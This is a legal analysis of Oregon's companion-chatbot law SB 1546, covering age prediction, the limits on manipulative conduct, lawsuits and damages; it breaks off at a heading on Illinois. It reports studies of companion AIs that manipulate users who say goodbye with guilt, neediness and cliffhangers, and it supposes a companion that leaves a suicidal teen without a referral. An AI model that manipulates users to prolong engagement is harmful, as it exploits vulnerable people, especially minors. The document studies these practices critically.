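The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. In January 2026, OpenAI began adding another check to ChatGPT, which it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and the age of the account. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change over time.

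If the system moves an adult into the teen version, they can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

The system sometimes mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults. At times it classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in March 2026 by The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would be treated as adults. OpenAI indefinitely postponed its planned erotic chats for adults that March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

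The system may have improved since, but it did poorly in a later test. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, reports that none of its test accounts registered to adults switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. New test accounts may lack the history the system relies on, so this result doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers. But if a companion covered by Oregon's law acknowledged that a user was 13, its operator could hardly deny having reason to believe it.

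TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults have also been placed in teen mode. The institute estimates that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If about 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point of error would misclassify about nine million adults as teens.

If a company treats users as minors whenever its software estimates a 30% chance that they are, instead of 70%, it will identify more minors but also misclassify more adults. Oregon's law sets no percentage, but it gives operators a reason to choose the lower one, since it penalizes them for mistreating minors and gives adults no right to be treated as adults. The lower threshold would be expensive for an app that sells romance, because the app would have to switch off its main product for everyone it treats as a minor.

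### The privacy objection

Some of the misclassified adults complained that proving their age invaded their privacy. This objection is stronger for companion chatbots than for most services, because users tell the chatbots things they tell nobody else. Age prediction scans those conversations for a purpose the user didn't choose. Correcting a wrong age estimate can require a face scan or an ID, which creates a record linking the user's identity to a very private account.

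Defenders of age estimation can reply that a companion chatbot already stores and analyzes its users' conversations, and that Oregon doesn't require anyone to show an ID. When OpenAI verifies a user's age through Persona, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. An adult who doesn't want to verify their age can generally keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on.

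That reply is a convincing defense of Oregon's law, because the law lets operators choose a less intrusive method or give every user the protections meant for minors. It is less comforting to an adult misclassified as a minor, who must either trust two companies with sensitive information or accept a restricted service.

### What the law limits

The examples below are illustrations, and a court could disagree with any of them.

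| What the operator must try to prevent | Probably within the limit | Probably outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient or human | "I'm a real girl, I promise" | Explaining how a chatbot works |
| Simulated emotional dependence | "I'd be nothing without you" | "Good to see you again" |
| Romantic interest or sexual innuendo | Calling the user "my boyfriend" | Advice on asking a classmate to a dance |
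| Romantic role-play between adults and minors | Playing a teacher in love with the user | Explaining why such a relationship is abusive |
| Sexually explicit images or suggestions | Urging the user to have sex | Answering a question about contraception |
| Rewards meant to prolong use | Bonus points for chatting past midnight | A cheerful greeting |
| Guilt when the user tries to leave | "You're leaving me all alone" | "Goodnight, sleep well" |
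| Misrepresentation of what the companion is or can do | Claiming to be a licensed therapist | Admitting it doesn't know how it was trained |

The final text requires only reasonable measures, although Senator Reynolds told listeners of Frost's program that operators "can't use these manipulative tools" with minors. An operator hasn't necessarily broken the law if its well-tested companion makes one flirtatious remark. Reasonable measures would probably include clear instructions to the companion, a filter on its replies, tests with accounts posing as teenagers, and fixes for problems that users report. An operator that instructs its characters to flirt with everyone, including minors, could not claim that its measures were reasonable.

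#### Emotional dependence

The limit on dependence covers a chatbot that claims to need the user, but not one that encourages the user to need it, for instance by telling a lonely teenager that nobody else understands. FPF warns that the phrase "simulate emotional dependence" is open-ended and could cover many common chatbot behaviors. It is hard to say whether "I missed you" counts. Friends say it as a pleasantry, but a companion that greets a child with it every afternoon presents itself as someone who suffers when the child is away.

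#### Sexual content

Operators must use reasonable measures to stop the companion and its platform from producing images of sexually explicit conduct, or from suggesting or stating that the minor should engage in it. The law borrows the term "sexually explicit conduct" from Oregon's criminal code. This duty doesn't mention written erotica. If a companion writes a sex scene about two fictional adults without suggesting that the minor do anything, a plaintiff would have to rely on the separate limit on romantic interest and innuendo, which is the worst drafted of the limits.

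#### Rewards

The limit on rewards covers a "system of rewards or affirmations", whether or not it runs on a variable schedule, in which rewards arrive unpredictably. Unpredictable rewards, like those from a slot machine, tend to keep people playing. Daily streaks and surprise gifts probably count as a system, though a single compliment doesn't.

The limit also depends on the operator's purpose, which can be either to maximize time with the companion or to reinforce "behavior". The law doesn't say which behavior, so read literally, the limit would cover a companion that systematically praises a teenager for exercising or finishing an essay. A court might confine the word to behavior that keeps the user engaged, since the rest of the law's sentence concerns engagement.

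#### Guilt at the end of a conversation

When a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete the account, the companion may not respond with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. A message the next morning saying that the companion spent the night alone arguably comes too late to count as a response to the goodbye, but it would still simulate dependence.

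#### Misrepresentation

A companion chatbot may not make a material misrepresentation about its identity, capabilities or training data, or about whether the user is talking to AI. "Material" generally means important enough to affect someone's decisions. A false claim to be a trained counselor would be material, but a dragon character's claim to be 900 years old wouldn't be.

Statements about training data are harder to control because language models often describe themselves inaccurately. The law doesn't require the falsehood to be deliberate. An operator can reduce the risk by putting correct facts in the standing instructions and telling the companion to say when it doesn't have the information.

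### Does the law cover a romantic chatbot that admits it is AI?

Subsection (4)(a) of SB 1546 covers statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are "interacting with another natural person". It gives four kinds of example after the word "including": claims to be sentient or human, simulated dependence, romantic interest or sexual innuendo, and romantic role-play between adults and minors.

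Suppose a companion chatbot tells a 15-year-old, "I'm an AI, and I'm in love with you." The chatbot has simulated romantic interest, but its statement would not lead a reasonable person to conclude that it was human.

On a narrow reading, this subsection allows the statement, because the examples only illustrate the general rule and a romantic statement counts only if it makes the speaker seem human. The grammar supports this reading, as do two legislative summaries, one by Hart and one printed at the top of the final version from the Oregon Legislative Assembly. Both describe the provision only as a rule against seeming human, though neither is part of the law and both leave out the examples. A clearer ban was also possible, since Gluck's comparison shows that Washington's law lists "mimicking romantic partnership" as a prohibited technique in its own right.

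On a broad reading, the legislature decided that all the listed statements count, even if the companion admits to being AI. The strongest support for this reading is the duty to tell every known minor that the companion is artificial. A reasonable person who had just read that disclosure wouldn't be fooled by a declaration of love, so on the narrow reading, an operator that made the disclosure would have little left to prevent.

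The law also has a separate rule against misrepresenting whether the user is talking to AI. That rule was already in the bill the Oregon Legislative Assembly printed at the start of the session, before the Senate added the list. If the list covered only statements that make a chatbot seem human, it would add little to that rule.

The examples don't fit the narrow reading well. A chatbot can claim to be sentient while admitting that it is software, and role-playing an adult in love with a child doesn't usually convince anyone that a human is typing. FPF treats simulated dependence as prohibited in itself, which is consistent with the broad reading.

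The broad reading is more persuasive, partly because Oregon's rules of interpretation require judges to give effect to every provision where they can. A court could adopt it without ignoring the grammar by judging each statement apart from any disclosure. For example, "I've been thinking about you all day" is something a person would say. But the outcome is uncertain, and a broader ban is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

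Under the narrow reading, an operator could offer a 15-year-old a chatbot girlfriend that is openly artificial, as long as the operator followed the limits on sexual content, rewards, guilt and misrepresentation. This would surprise most people, since the law was written to protect children from manipulative companions.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

There is good evidence that companion apps used the tactics Oregon's guilt rule is aimed at. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a language model played the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion, said goodbye, and recorded the reply. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified each reply by hand.

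PolyBuzz's companions gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time and Talkie's 57%. The rates were lower for Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would reduce it to 31%.

An operator sued in Oregon might claim that no reasonable measure can stop a language model from pleading with users. The plaintiff could respond by citing the zero for Flourish, which suggests that one app did prevent it.

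To test whether such replies work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Each participant received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | The companion's reply | Average extra time | Within Oregon's limit on guilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
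| Curiosity | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | Probably not |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | Doubtful |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | Probably |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | Probably |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | Yes |
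| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | No |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The most effective was hinting at a secret, which Oregon's rule is least likely to cover because the companion isn't expressing distress or asking for sympathy. People who received that reply sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after an ordinary goodbye. The neediest reply, which the rule clearly covers, added the least time.

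An operator could therefore comply with the guilt rule and still hold a teenager's attention with cliffhangers. A plaintiff might argue that cliffhangers violate the limit on rewards because the promised secret is a reward meant to maximize time spent with the companion. That argument could work if the companion used cliffhangers systematically, but it would be weak for a single tease.

The ranking might be different for real companion users. Participants had known the chatbot for 15 minutes. The researchers expected guilt to matter less in such a short acquaintance, and they found no sign that guilt explained why people stayed. A 14-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months might find "I need you" much harder to ignore. The experiment tested adults and told them when to say goodbye, so it can't show how large the effect is on minors.

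Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. 43% of people answered politely, some telling the chatbot it had been good company.

The rule can apply only when a user signals that they want to stop. In the records the researchers examined, 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest, so the rule is most likely to matter for heavy users.

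Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid the cruder tactics. In a later experiment, the researchers found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. Needy and coercive language had the strongest effect.

There is less evidence on lasting dependence. The weeks-long experiment in which a relationship-seeking AI increased attachment supports regulating design, but it tested a general style and didn't separately test the statements on Oregon's list.

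### How leading services treat minors

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, whereas OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but changes how it behaves for them. Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has automatically used a teen version for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The teen version of ChatGPT is the same app with different settings, instructions and filters. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it bars romantic language and implied feelings. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 also prohibit the model from claiming consciousness, suggesting that it has a body or taking part in first-person sexual role-play, even if the role-play isn't explicit.

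These rules closely resemble Oregon's list, although the law probably doesn't cover ChatGPT. They go further by restricting romantic language whether or not the chatbot has disclosed that it is AI, which avoids Oregon's drafting problem. They also prohibit encouraging emotional dependence, so they address the teenager's attachment to the chatbot as well as the chatbot's simulated attachment to the teenager.

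Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point to a possible conflict in the product. Teenagers can make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which may encourage attachment even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that explicit rules are easier to enforce than rules about tone. Its testers used teen accounts to send more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person, even though the new rules were supposed to reduce this. Oregon's operators can expect the same difficulty, because a filter can detect a sex scene far more easily than it can detect whether "I'm always here for you" simulates dependence.

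Parental alerts, another of the teen protections, also performed poorly. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written from inside the project, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent. The parent received no alert. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Oregon's law doesn't require parental alerts.

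Barring minors, as Character.AI did, avoids most of these difficulties if it keeps them out. But a ban in the terms of service doesn't exempt an operator from Oregon's rules. If a 14-year-old signs up with a false birthday and then tells the companion about starting ninth grade, the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor and must apply the limits or close the account.

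## Who can sue, and what must they prove?

To win a lawsuit under SB 1546, a person must prove that an operator broke the law and that the violation caused them a real loss or injury. A missing notice or a skipped break reminder isn't enough on its own. Lost money clearly counts, and emotional distress probably does too.

No court has interpreted SB 1546's section on lawsuits yet, so the best guide is the Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA), Oregon's general consumer protection law, which gives a right to sue in similar words. According to Public.Law's *ORS 646.638 Civil action by private party*, a person can sue over an "ascertainable loss of money or property" caused by another person's willful use of an unlawful trade practice. SB 1546 also refers to an ascertainable loss, but adds "or other injury in fact" and leaves out "willful". An operator can therefore be liable for a violation it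 didn't intend, although many of the duties toward minors require only reasonable measures.

### An individual

SB 1546 gives the right to sue to "an individual". The Oregon Legislature's summary at the top of the House version and Hart's (2026) *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary* refer instead to a user, but neither summary is part of the law. A father who pays for his daughter's subscription could therefore sue over his own lost money, even if he has never opened the app.

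"Individual" normally means a human being. A rival company or a campaign group probably can't sue in its own name, however clear the violation.

### A loss of money or property

Under the UTPA, almost any loss of money is enough. In *Clark v. Eddie Bauer LLC* (2023), the Oregon Supreme Court explained that an ascertainable loss is one that someone can observe or establish, even if they can't measure it exactly. The loss can be smaller than a court would normally consider.

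Susan Clark bought a fleece for $19.99 at an Eddie Bauer outlet. The tag gave a price of $39.99, but Clark alleged that the company had never sold the fleece for that much. Eddie Bauer argued that she had received exactly the fleece she expected and had lost only the feeling of getting a bargain. The court disagreed, holding that the money Clark spent was a loss if she would not have bought the fleece had she known the truth.

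By this reasoning, the fee for a companion chatbot subscription is a loss if the violation led the user to pay it. Someone who pays $10 a month because they believe a human is writing to them has lost $10 a month, even if other customers found the conversations worth the price. The fee isn't a loss caused by the violation if the user knew the companion was software when they subscribed, because the missing notice didn't lead them to pay.

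The loss must already have happened. In the Oregon Supreme Court case *Paul v. Providence Health System-Oregon*, a thief had stolen disks and tapes holding the records of about 365,000 patients from an employee's car. The patients sued for distress and financial harm, including the cost of monitoring their credit, but didn't allege that anyone had used or even viewed the records. According to Willamette University's (2012) summary, they lost because the possibility of future harm wasn't enough. By the same reasoning, a mother who buys monitoring software in case a chatbot harms her son would struggle to recover the cost, while the bill for treating a problem he already has would be a present loss.

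### "Or other injury in fact"

The UTPA doesn't let private plaintiffs sue over physical pain, emotional distress or humiliation alone. If SB 1546 had copied the UTPA's wording, a teenager who used a free app and became seriously depressed might have had no claim without a medical bill or some other expense.

"Injury in fact" is a term from federal law on who may sue. It means a concrete harm to the person suing, which can be physical, financial or emotional. A breach of a statute doesn't qualify by itself. Oregon judges try to give legal terms their established meaning, so they would probably start with the federal definition.

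An operator could argue that "other injury" covers only economic harms, because the phrase follows "money or property". But courts already read "ascertainable loss" so broadly that, on this reading, the added words would cover almost nothing new. It would also be strange for a law about suicide and emotional manipulation to exclude physical and emotional harm. The staff summaries also support the broader reading: Hart's refers to a user "harmed" and Nieubuurt's to "loss or injury".

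Distress would probably qualify if the plaintiff can show that it was real, for example through messages written at the time, a change at school or a therapist's notes. The law doesn't say how serious an injury must be, but brief irritation at a clingy message might not qualify.

Dependence is harder to classify. A user who talks to a companion every evening and enjoys it has a habit, which a court might not consider an injury. The same user has a much better claim if they stop sleeping, drop their friends or panic when the app is down. An expert could describe those effects without proving that the user meets the definition of addiction.

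### The link to the violation

The loss or injury must come "as a result of" the violation. The UTPA uses the same phrase, which the Oregon Supreme Court's *Bohr v. Tillamook County Creamery Association* (2025) interprets as requiring proof of causation. Whether the plaintiff must also have relied on something the company said depends on the violation and the loss. When a company has failed to disclose something, the court considers it artificial to require proof that the customer relied on the silence.

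A user who saw no AI notice therefore shouldn't have to prove that they looked for one. They would still have to show that its absence made a difference, perhaps because with a notice they would have stopped confiding in the companion or canceled their subscription.

*Bohr* may also help subscribers whose operator had no suicide protocol. The plaintiffs said that Tillamook had marketed its dairy products as coming from small coastal farms when most of the milk came from a huge operation in eastern Oregon. They argued, among other theories, that false advertising made the products illegal to sell, so every buyer had lost the purchase price, including buyers who never saw an advertisement. The court allowed that theory to go forward without proof of reliance.

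SB 1546 forbids an operator to give users in Oregon access to a companion without a protocol. A subscriber to a service without one could argue that the operator had no right to supply it and should return the fee, even if the subscriber was never in crisis. The argument is promising but untested. *Bohr* decided only what plaintiffs must allege at the start of a case, and one judge questioned whether the illegal-product theory describes a real loss, according to LexPlug's *Bohr v. Tillamook County Creamery Assn*.

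SB 1546 directs these cases to "a court of this state". A company based elsewhere may still be able to move a claim worth more than $75,000 to federal court. The plaintiff would have to show an injury in fact there regardless of SB 1546, because the US Constitution requires one.

### A parent whose child died after a missed referral

Suppose a 16-year-old in Salem repeatedly tells a companion chatbot that he wants to die. The chatbot never refers him to the 988 crisis line, and he dies by suicide.

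His mother is an individual, and her grief is a real injury. But the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 30 — Actions and Suits in Particular Cases* (2023) allows a parent to recover damages for a child's death only through the wrongful-death statute. SB 1546 doesn't mention that rule, so a court would probably apply both laws rather than assume that the newer one created an unstated exception.

Wrongful death is a separate claim. The personal representative, who administers the boy's estate and can be a parent, brings it for the benefit of his parents and other close relatives. The representative can sue if the boy could have sued over the same act or omission had he lived. SB 1546 could help meet that condition, because it would have given him a claim over the missing referral. The family could also rely on negligence or product liability, as the Raines have done in California, so its case wouldn't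 depend on whether the companion fits Oregon's definition.

Damages in a successful wrongful-death case can cover medical and burial costs, the boy's suffering before he died and his parents' loss of his companionship. They can also include punitive damages if he could have recovered them had he lived. These sums could be far larger than $1,000.

According to Justia's *Section 30.075* (2025), the boy's own claim for his injuries also survives his death, and his representative can bring it. But if the representative sues for wrongful death, damages for the boy's suffering before he died are available only in that suit, according to FindLaw's *Oregon Revised Statutes Remedies and Special Actions and Proceedings § 30.075* (2023). It is unclear whether the representative could add SB 1546's statutory damages and attorney fees, so a careful lawyer would ask for them and let the judge decide.

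The family would have no trouble proving injury. The companion's repeated failures would also give them a better chance of proving a violation than a single missed message would.

Causation would be the hardest part to prove. The family would generally have to show that a referral would more likely than not have changed what happened, and there is little evidence about how often people act on a chatbot's referral. The operator would argue that the boy would have ignored the link. The family's response would be much more convincing if he had contacted a crisis line before or had asked the companion whom he could talk to. The family could also argue that the operator owed him further intervention beyond a phone number.

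### A teenager kept online by guilt

Suppose a 15-year-old has told her companion chatbot her age. Whenever she says goodnight, it tells her how lonely it will be. She stays up late most nights for four months, her grades fall and she starts seeing a counselor.

A parent with custody can sue for her injury under Chapter 30, or she can sue through an adult whom the court appoints to act for her. Her parents could claim the counselor's bills, but they probably couldn't recover for the strain on their own relationship with her. The Oregon Court of Appeals held in 1987 that parents can't recover for the lost companionship of a negligently injured child, a ruling listed in the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotation*. Oregon law does compensate parents for lost companionship when a child dies.

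The operator knew the girl's age, so it had to take reasonable measures to prevent these messages, and the nightly pleas suggest that it didn't.

Her lost sleep, distress and falling grades should count as an injury in fact, and the counselor's bills are a loss of money. Under the UTPA's wording, only the bills would count. If she had only stayed an extra minute or so now and then, like the adults in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, her claim would be much weaker.

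Her chat history would be unusually good evidence of causation, since it would show each goodbye, the reply and how long she stayed afterward. The operator would look for other explanations, such as trouble at home or hours on other apps. She wouldn't need to prove that the companion caused all her problems. But she would need to connect some real harm to the guilt messages rather than to the companion in general, because the law doesn't prohibit a companion from being enjoyable to talk to.

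### An adult who merely saw no notice

A man chats with a companion on a free app for a week. The app doesn't disclose that the companion is AI, and a reasonable person would think it was human. The man guesses on the first day that it is software, enjoys the conversations and later reads about SB 1546.

The operator has violated the law, but the man should lose because statutory damages still require an injury. He spent nothing, nobody deceived him and the missing notice didn't harm him. The Oregon Supreme Court has suggested that the UTPA's loss requirement may exist to keep out a similar kind of plaintiff, a customer who noticed a false claim but never acted on it.

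Small changes to the facts would give him a case. If he had believed the companion was a woman in Eugene and bought her virtual gifts, he could claim the money he spent on them. If he had spent nothing but was humiliated when he learned the truth, he would have to rely on "other injury in fact", and a court could reasonably rule for or against him.

### What a successful plaintiff can get

A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't define actual damages. If a court limited them to economic losses, a plaintiff whose only injury was distress could still claim the $1,000 per violation. Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act sets statutory damages at $200 but also allows punitive damages, which SB 1546 doesn't mention.

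The plaintiff can also seek an injunction, a court order to prevent or stop the violation. A judge could order an operator to add a missing notice or fix its break reminders, which would protect other users too. For a large company, such an order might matter more than a single payment of $1,000.

A court "may" award attorney fees and costs to a plaintiff who wins, so the judge can also refuse them. That uncertainty affects whether people can find a lawyer, since few lawyers would sue a technology company for a share of $1,000. The provision covers only plaintiffs, so an operator that wins can't use it to recover its own fees.

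Paying damages doesn't release an operator from its other legal duties. A plaintiff could sue under both SB 1546 and Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act if the operator had willfully used a practice listed in that act and caused a loss of money.

### How long a plaintiff has to sue

SB 1546 sets no filing deadline, so the general deadlines apply. These are mainly in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 12 — Limitations of Actions and Suits* (2025), which has several that could apply to a suit under the law.

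| Kind of claim | Deadline | Does it fit SB 1546? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability created by statute, other than a penalty (ORS 12.080) | Six years | Yes, especially for a lost fee |
| Injury to a person or their rights, not arising from a contract (ORS 12.110) | Two years | Yes, especially for distress or physical harm |
| Penalty owed to the injured party (ORS 12.100) | Three years | Possibly, if the $1,000 is a penalty |
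| Penalty owed to whoever brings the case (ORS 12.130) | One year | Probably not, since the plaintiff must be injured |
| Wrongful death (ORS 30.020) | Three years | Only for a wrongful-death case |

The two most likely deadlines for suing are two years and six years, but the rules that set them refer to each other confusingly. The six-year rule excludes claims covered by the two-year rule, and the two-year rule excludes claims "especially enumerated" elsewhere in the chapter. A plaintiff would argue that SB 1546 created a new liability, so the six-year limit applies. An operator would answer that a claim for emotional harm is an ordinary injury claim with a two-year limit.

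The plaintiff has the better argument for a refund of fees, but the answer for emotional harm is uncertain. The six-year period is therefore not safe to rely on. Filing within two years would meet every possible deadline except the least likely one. The filing date counts only if the plaintiff serves the court papers on the operator within 60 days.

Minors usually have longer to sue because the time limit is paused while they are under 18. The pause can't add more than five years or extend the deadline past their 19th birthday. If the two-year limit applies, someone injured on their 14th birthday would have until they turned 19 instead of 16. The time limit is also paused for people whose mental condition prevents them from understanding their legal rights, a demanding standard that ordinary depression probably wouldn't meet.

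The period for filing a wrongful-death suit normally starts when the family discovers, or reasonably should have discovered, the injury that caused the death, but it ends no later than three years after the death. In an older malpractice case listed in OregonLaws' *ORS 12.110*, the court applied this three-year limit instead of the two-year malpractice limit. A court would probably apply it to a death involving a chatbot too.

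### Can the attorney general act?

SB 1546 doesn't name any official or agency to enforce it. Unlike the UTPA and Oregon's consumer privacy law, it provides only for private suits (Miller Nash, 2026). The attorney general can still act against companion operators under other laws.

According to *Clark*, the UTPA lets the state sue in the public interest without proving that any consumer lost money. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 646 — Trade Practices and Antitrust Regulation* has sections on civil penalties and on court orders against unlawful practices. Under SB 1546, a private recovery leaves an operator's obligations under other laws in place, and the bill does not limit the state's existing powers.

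The state would need to show that an operator engaged in a practice on the UTPA's list, which has more than 79 entries. The legislature didn't add violations of SB 1546 to that list, but one entry prohibits claiming that a service has qualities or benefits it lacks. If an operator published a suicide protocol it never used, or advertised a companion as safe for teenagers when its own tests showed otherwise, the attorney general could sue over the false claim. If an operator failed to send break reminders but never claimed to send them, the failure would be much harder to fit into the list.

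The annual reporting duty may depend largely on operators' willingness to comply. If an operator never posts its count of crisis referrals, it is hard to think of anyone who would lose money or suffer an injury as a result, so no private person could easily sue. The attorney general would have no obvious claim unless the operator had said something false.

### Should enforcement depend on private suits?

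Senator Reynolds argued that without private suits, companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would escape accountability. She told Frost's program that they "make more money" when they fail to protect children, and that even the jury awards against social media companies that week were "pocket change" to them. If so, one award of $1,000 would have no effect, and her argument depends on large actual damages, many plaintiffs or court orders that change the product.

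Kristin Bride, the Oregon campaigner, said the most important result of the social media cases was the internal documents they made public, which she believes show companies putting profit before children's safety. This is a good argument for Oregon's law in particular, since the law's coverage depends on how a company designed its chatbot.

Oregon's first consumer protection laws, passed in 1965, took the opposite approach and let only district attorneys enforce them. Critics came to see the laws as weak, and in 1971 the attorney general, Lee Johnson, told legislators that poor enforcement was their most serious defect. Legislators responded with the UTPA, which allowed both public and private suits. That history supports letting individuals sue, but not relying on their suits alone.

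Bride's experience also shows the limits of private enforcement. She said in the interview that the app company she had sued was going bankrupt and that she didn't expect her case to be heard in court.

Nobody publicly testified against SB 1546, so the business case against private suits has come mainly from law firms and older disputes. When the small-business group NFIB joined a brief supporting Tillamook in *Bohr*, its Oregon director called small businesses "easy targets for frivolous and costly lawsuits" (NFIB, *Bohr v. Tillamook County Creamery concerns reliance requirement*, 2023). Troutman makes the same complaint about SB 1546 when it warns of plaintiffs who sue to force a settlement.

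The injury requirement addresses part of this objection. The man whose only complaint is that he saw no notice can't collect $1,000, and a lawyer can't build a case just by searching apps for missing labels. The requirement gives less protection to a business whose chatbot may not be a companion, because a customer with a real injury could still put that business through an expensive lawsuit.

A public enforcer could publish guidance, warn a company before suing and act before anyone was hurt. Private plaintiffs can do none of this, and they can sue under SB 1546 only after an injury. The legislature could have kept the right to sue and also given the attorney general power to enforce the law directly. That would have closed the gap in reporting, but it would not have protected businesses from weak private claims.

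## How much could an operator have to pay?

An operator that breaches the same duty toward 5,000 users could owe $5 million or $4 billion under SB 1546, depending on how a court counts violations. The law awards $1,000 for each violation but doesn't define "violation". For most duties, a total near the lower figure is far more likely. Users can seek these sums in a class action, although the need to prove injury and the arbitration clauses in many apps' terms will keep some of them out.

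### The formula

Under SB 1546, a successful plaintiff recovers either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who proves $6,000 in counseling bills would recover that amount if the operator committed one violation, but $10,000 if it committed ten.

Once a court finds a violation, the operator owes the same $1,000 whether it broke the law by honest mistake or on purpose.

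The text also leaves open whether each violation must have hurt the plaintiff. It lets a person sue over an injury from "an operator's violation" and then awards $1,000 "for each violation", so a user harmed by one message might also claim $1,000 for each of a hundred others that had no effect. The operator would argue that damages cover only the violations that caused injury, because otherwise the injury requirement would mean little. That reading is more sensible, but the wording doesn't require it.

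### Three ways to count

Suppose a user has 40 sessions with a companion that sends 20 messages per session, and the service breaches the same duty throughout. The table assumes that every user can prove an injury.

| What counts as one violation | One user | 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| The breach toward each user | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Each session | $40,000 | $200 million |
| Each message | $800,000 | $4 billion |

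Troutman Pepper Locke warns that a violation might occur each time someone uses a deficient companion, or several times in one conversation. Baker Botts estimates that counting each message as a violation could take one user's claim to tens of thousands of dollars and a class action to tens of millions. If courts counted that way, those estimates would be too low, since a user could receive 100 messages in a weekend.

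Plaintiffs can recover $200 under the UTPA, which doesn't include the words "for each violation". SB 1546 does, so the legislature presumably meant some plaintiffs to collect more than once. But the phrase would still have an effect if a court counted one violation for each duty. A user injured by both a missing notice and a missing suicide protocol would then recover $2,000, however often they opened the app.

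The closest Oregon precedent concerns car insurance. A state law requires insurers to tell customers about their right to choose a repair shop, and lets customers recover the greater of actual damages or $100 "for each violation". In *Bellshaw v. Farmers Ins. Co.* (2025), the Oregon Supreme Court recounts that a trial court found Farmers' notice incomplete and awarded $100 per insured customer, or $26,319,200 in all.

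In *Bellshaw v. Farmers Ins. Co.* (2023), the Oregon Court of Appeals rejected customers' argument that a new claim arose each time Farmers renewed a policy without a proper notice. For nearly all the policies, the law required the notice only when the insurer first issued the policy, so the failure was one "discrete act" rather than a continuing wrong. The court was deciding whether the customers had sued in time, not how many times each could collect, but its reasoning favors operators when a duty arises only once. The Oregon Supreme Court later threw out the award because the trial court had wrongly held that a state regulator's approval of the wording made no difference. It sent the case back without reviewing the ruling on renewals.

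### Counting duty by duty

SB 1546's duties differ too much for one method of counting to fit them all.

| Duty | Most natural count | Argument for another count |
|---|---|---|
| Have a suicide protocol | One per user | Each session gives the user access again |
| Post a notice that the companion is AI | One per user | Each session can mislead the user again |
| Remind minors to take a break | One per missed reminder | An operator that never built the feature made one mistake |
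| Take reasonable measures against guilt, romance and other listed conduct | Probably one per user for each neglected duty | Each forbidden message shows a new failure |

An operator without a protocol is in breach from the day it opens to Oregon users until it adopts one, which looks like a single continuing violation. Even if the operator successfully argued that it committed one violation in total, not one per user, every injured user could still ask for $1,000, because the law measures each individual's recovery separately.

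Similar reasoning applies to a missing notice. If the companion sends 20 messages while the notice is missing from the screen, we wouldn't ordinarily say the notice was missing 20 times. Counting by session is more plausible than counting by message, since the duty to show the notice lasts as long as the service runs, unlike the insurer's duty in *Bellshaw*.

Break reminders are the easiest to count more than once, because the law requires one at least every three hours. If a minor had 40 sessions of 90 minutes each and a court adds them together, the total is 60 hours, so the operator would have missed 20 reminders and would owe $20,000. If the clock restarts with each session, no reminder was due and the operator would owe nothing for missed reminders.

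Forbidden messages aren't necessarily separate violations, which weakens what looks like the best case for a large award. If the 15-year-old's companion pleaded with her on 100 nights when she said goodnight, counting each plea would give her $100,000. But the operator's duty is to "undertake reasonable measures" to prevent such messages, so the violation is its failure to take those measures. The pleas are evidence of that failure and the cause of her injury.

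She could reply that the operator had a new chance to fix the problem after every plea. That argument is stronger if she complained and the operator ignored her. The wording still favors the operator, and on that reading she would get $1,000 or her actual damages, whichever is higher.

The total would reach $4 billion only if a court counted every reply in every conversation as a separate violation, and none of these duties fits that way of counting well. If a missed crisis referral is a violation at all, a court could count each one separately, but even a user in crisis doesn't express suicidal thoughts in every message.

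### The comparison with Illinois

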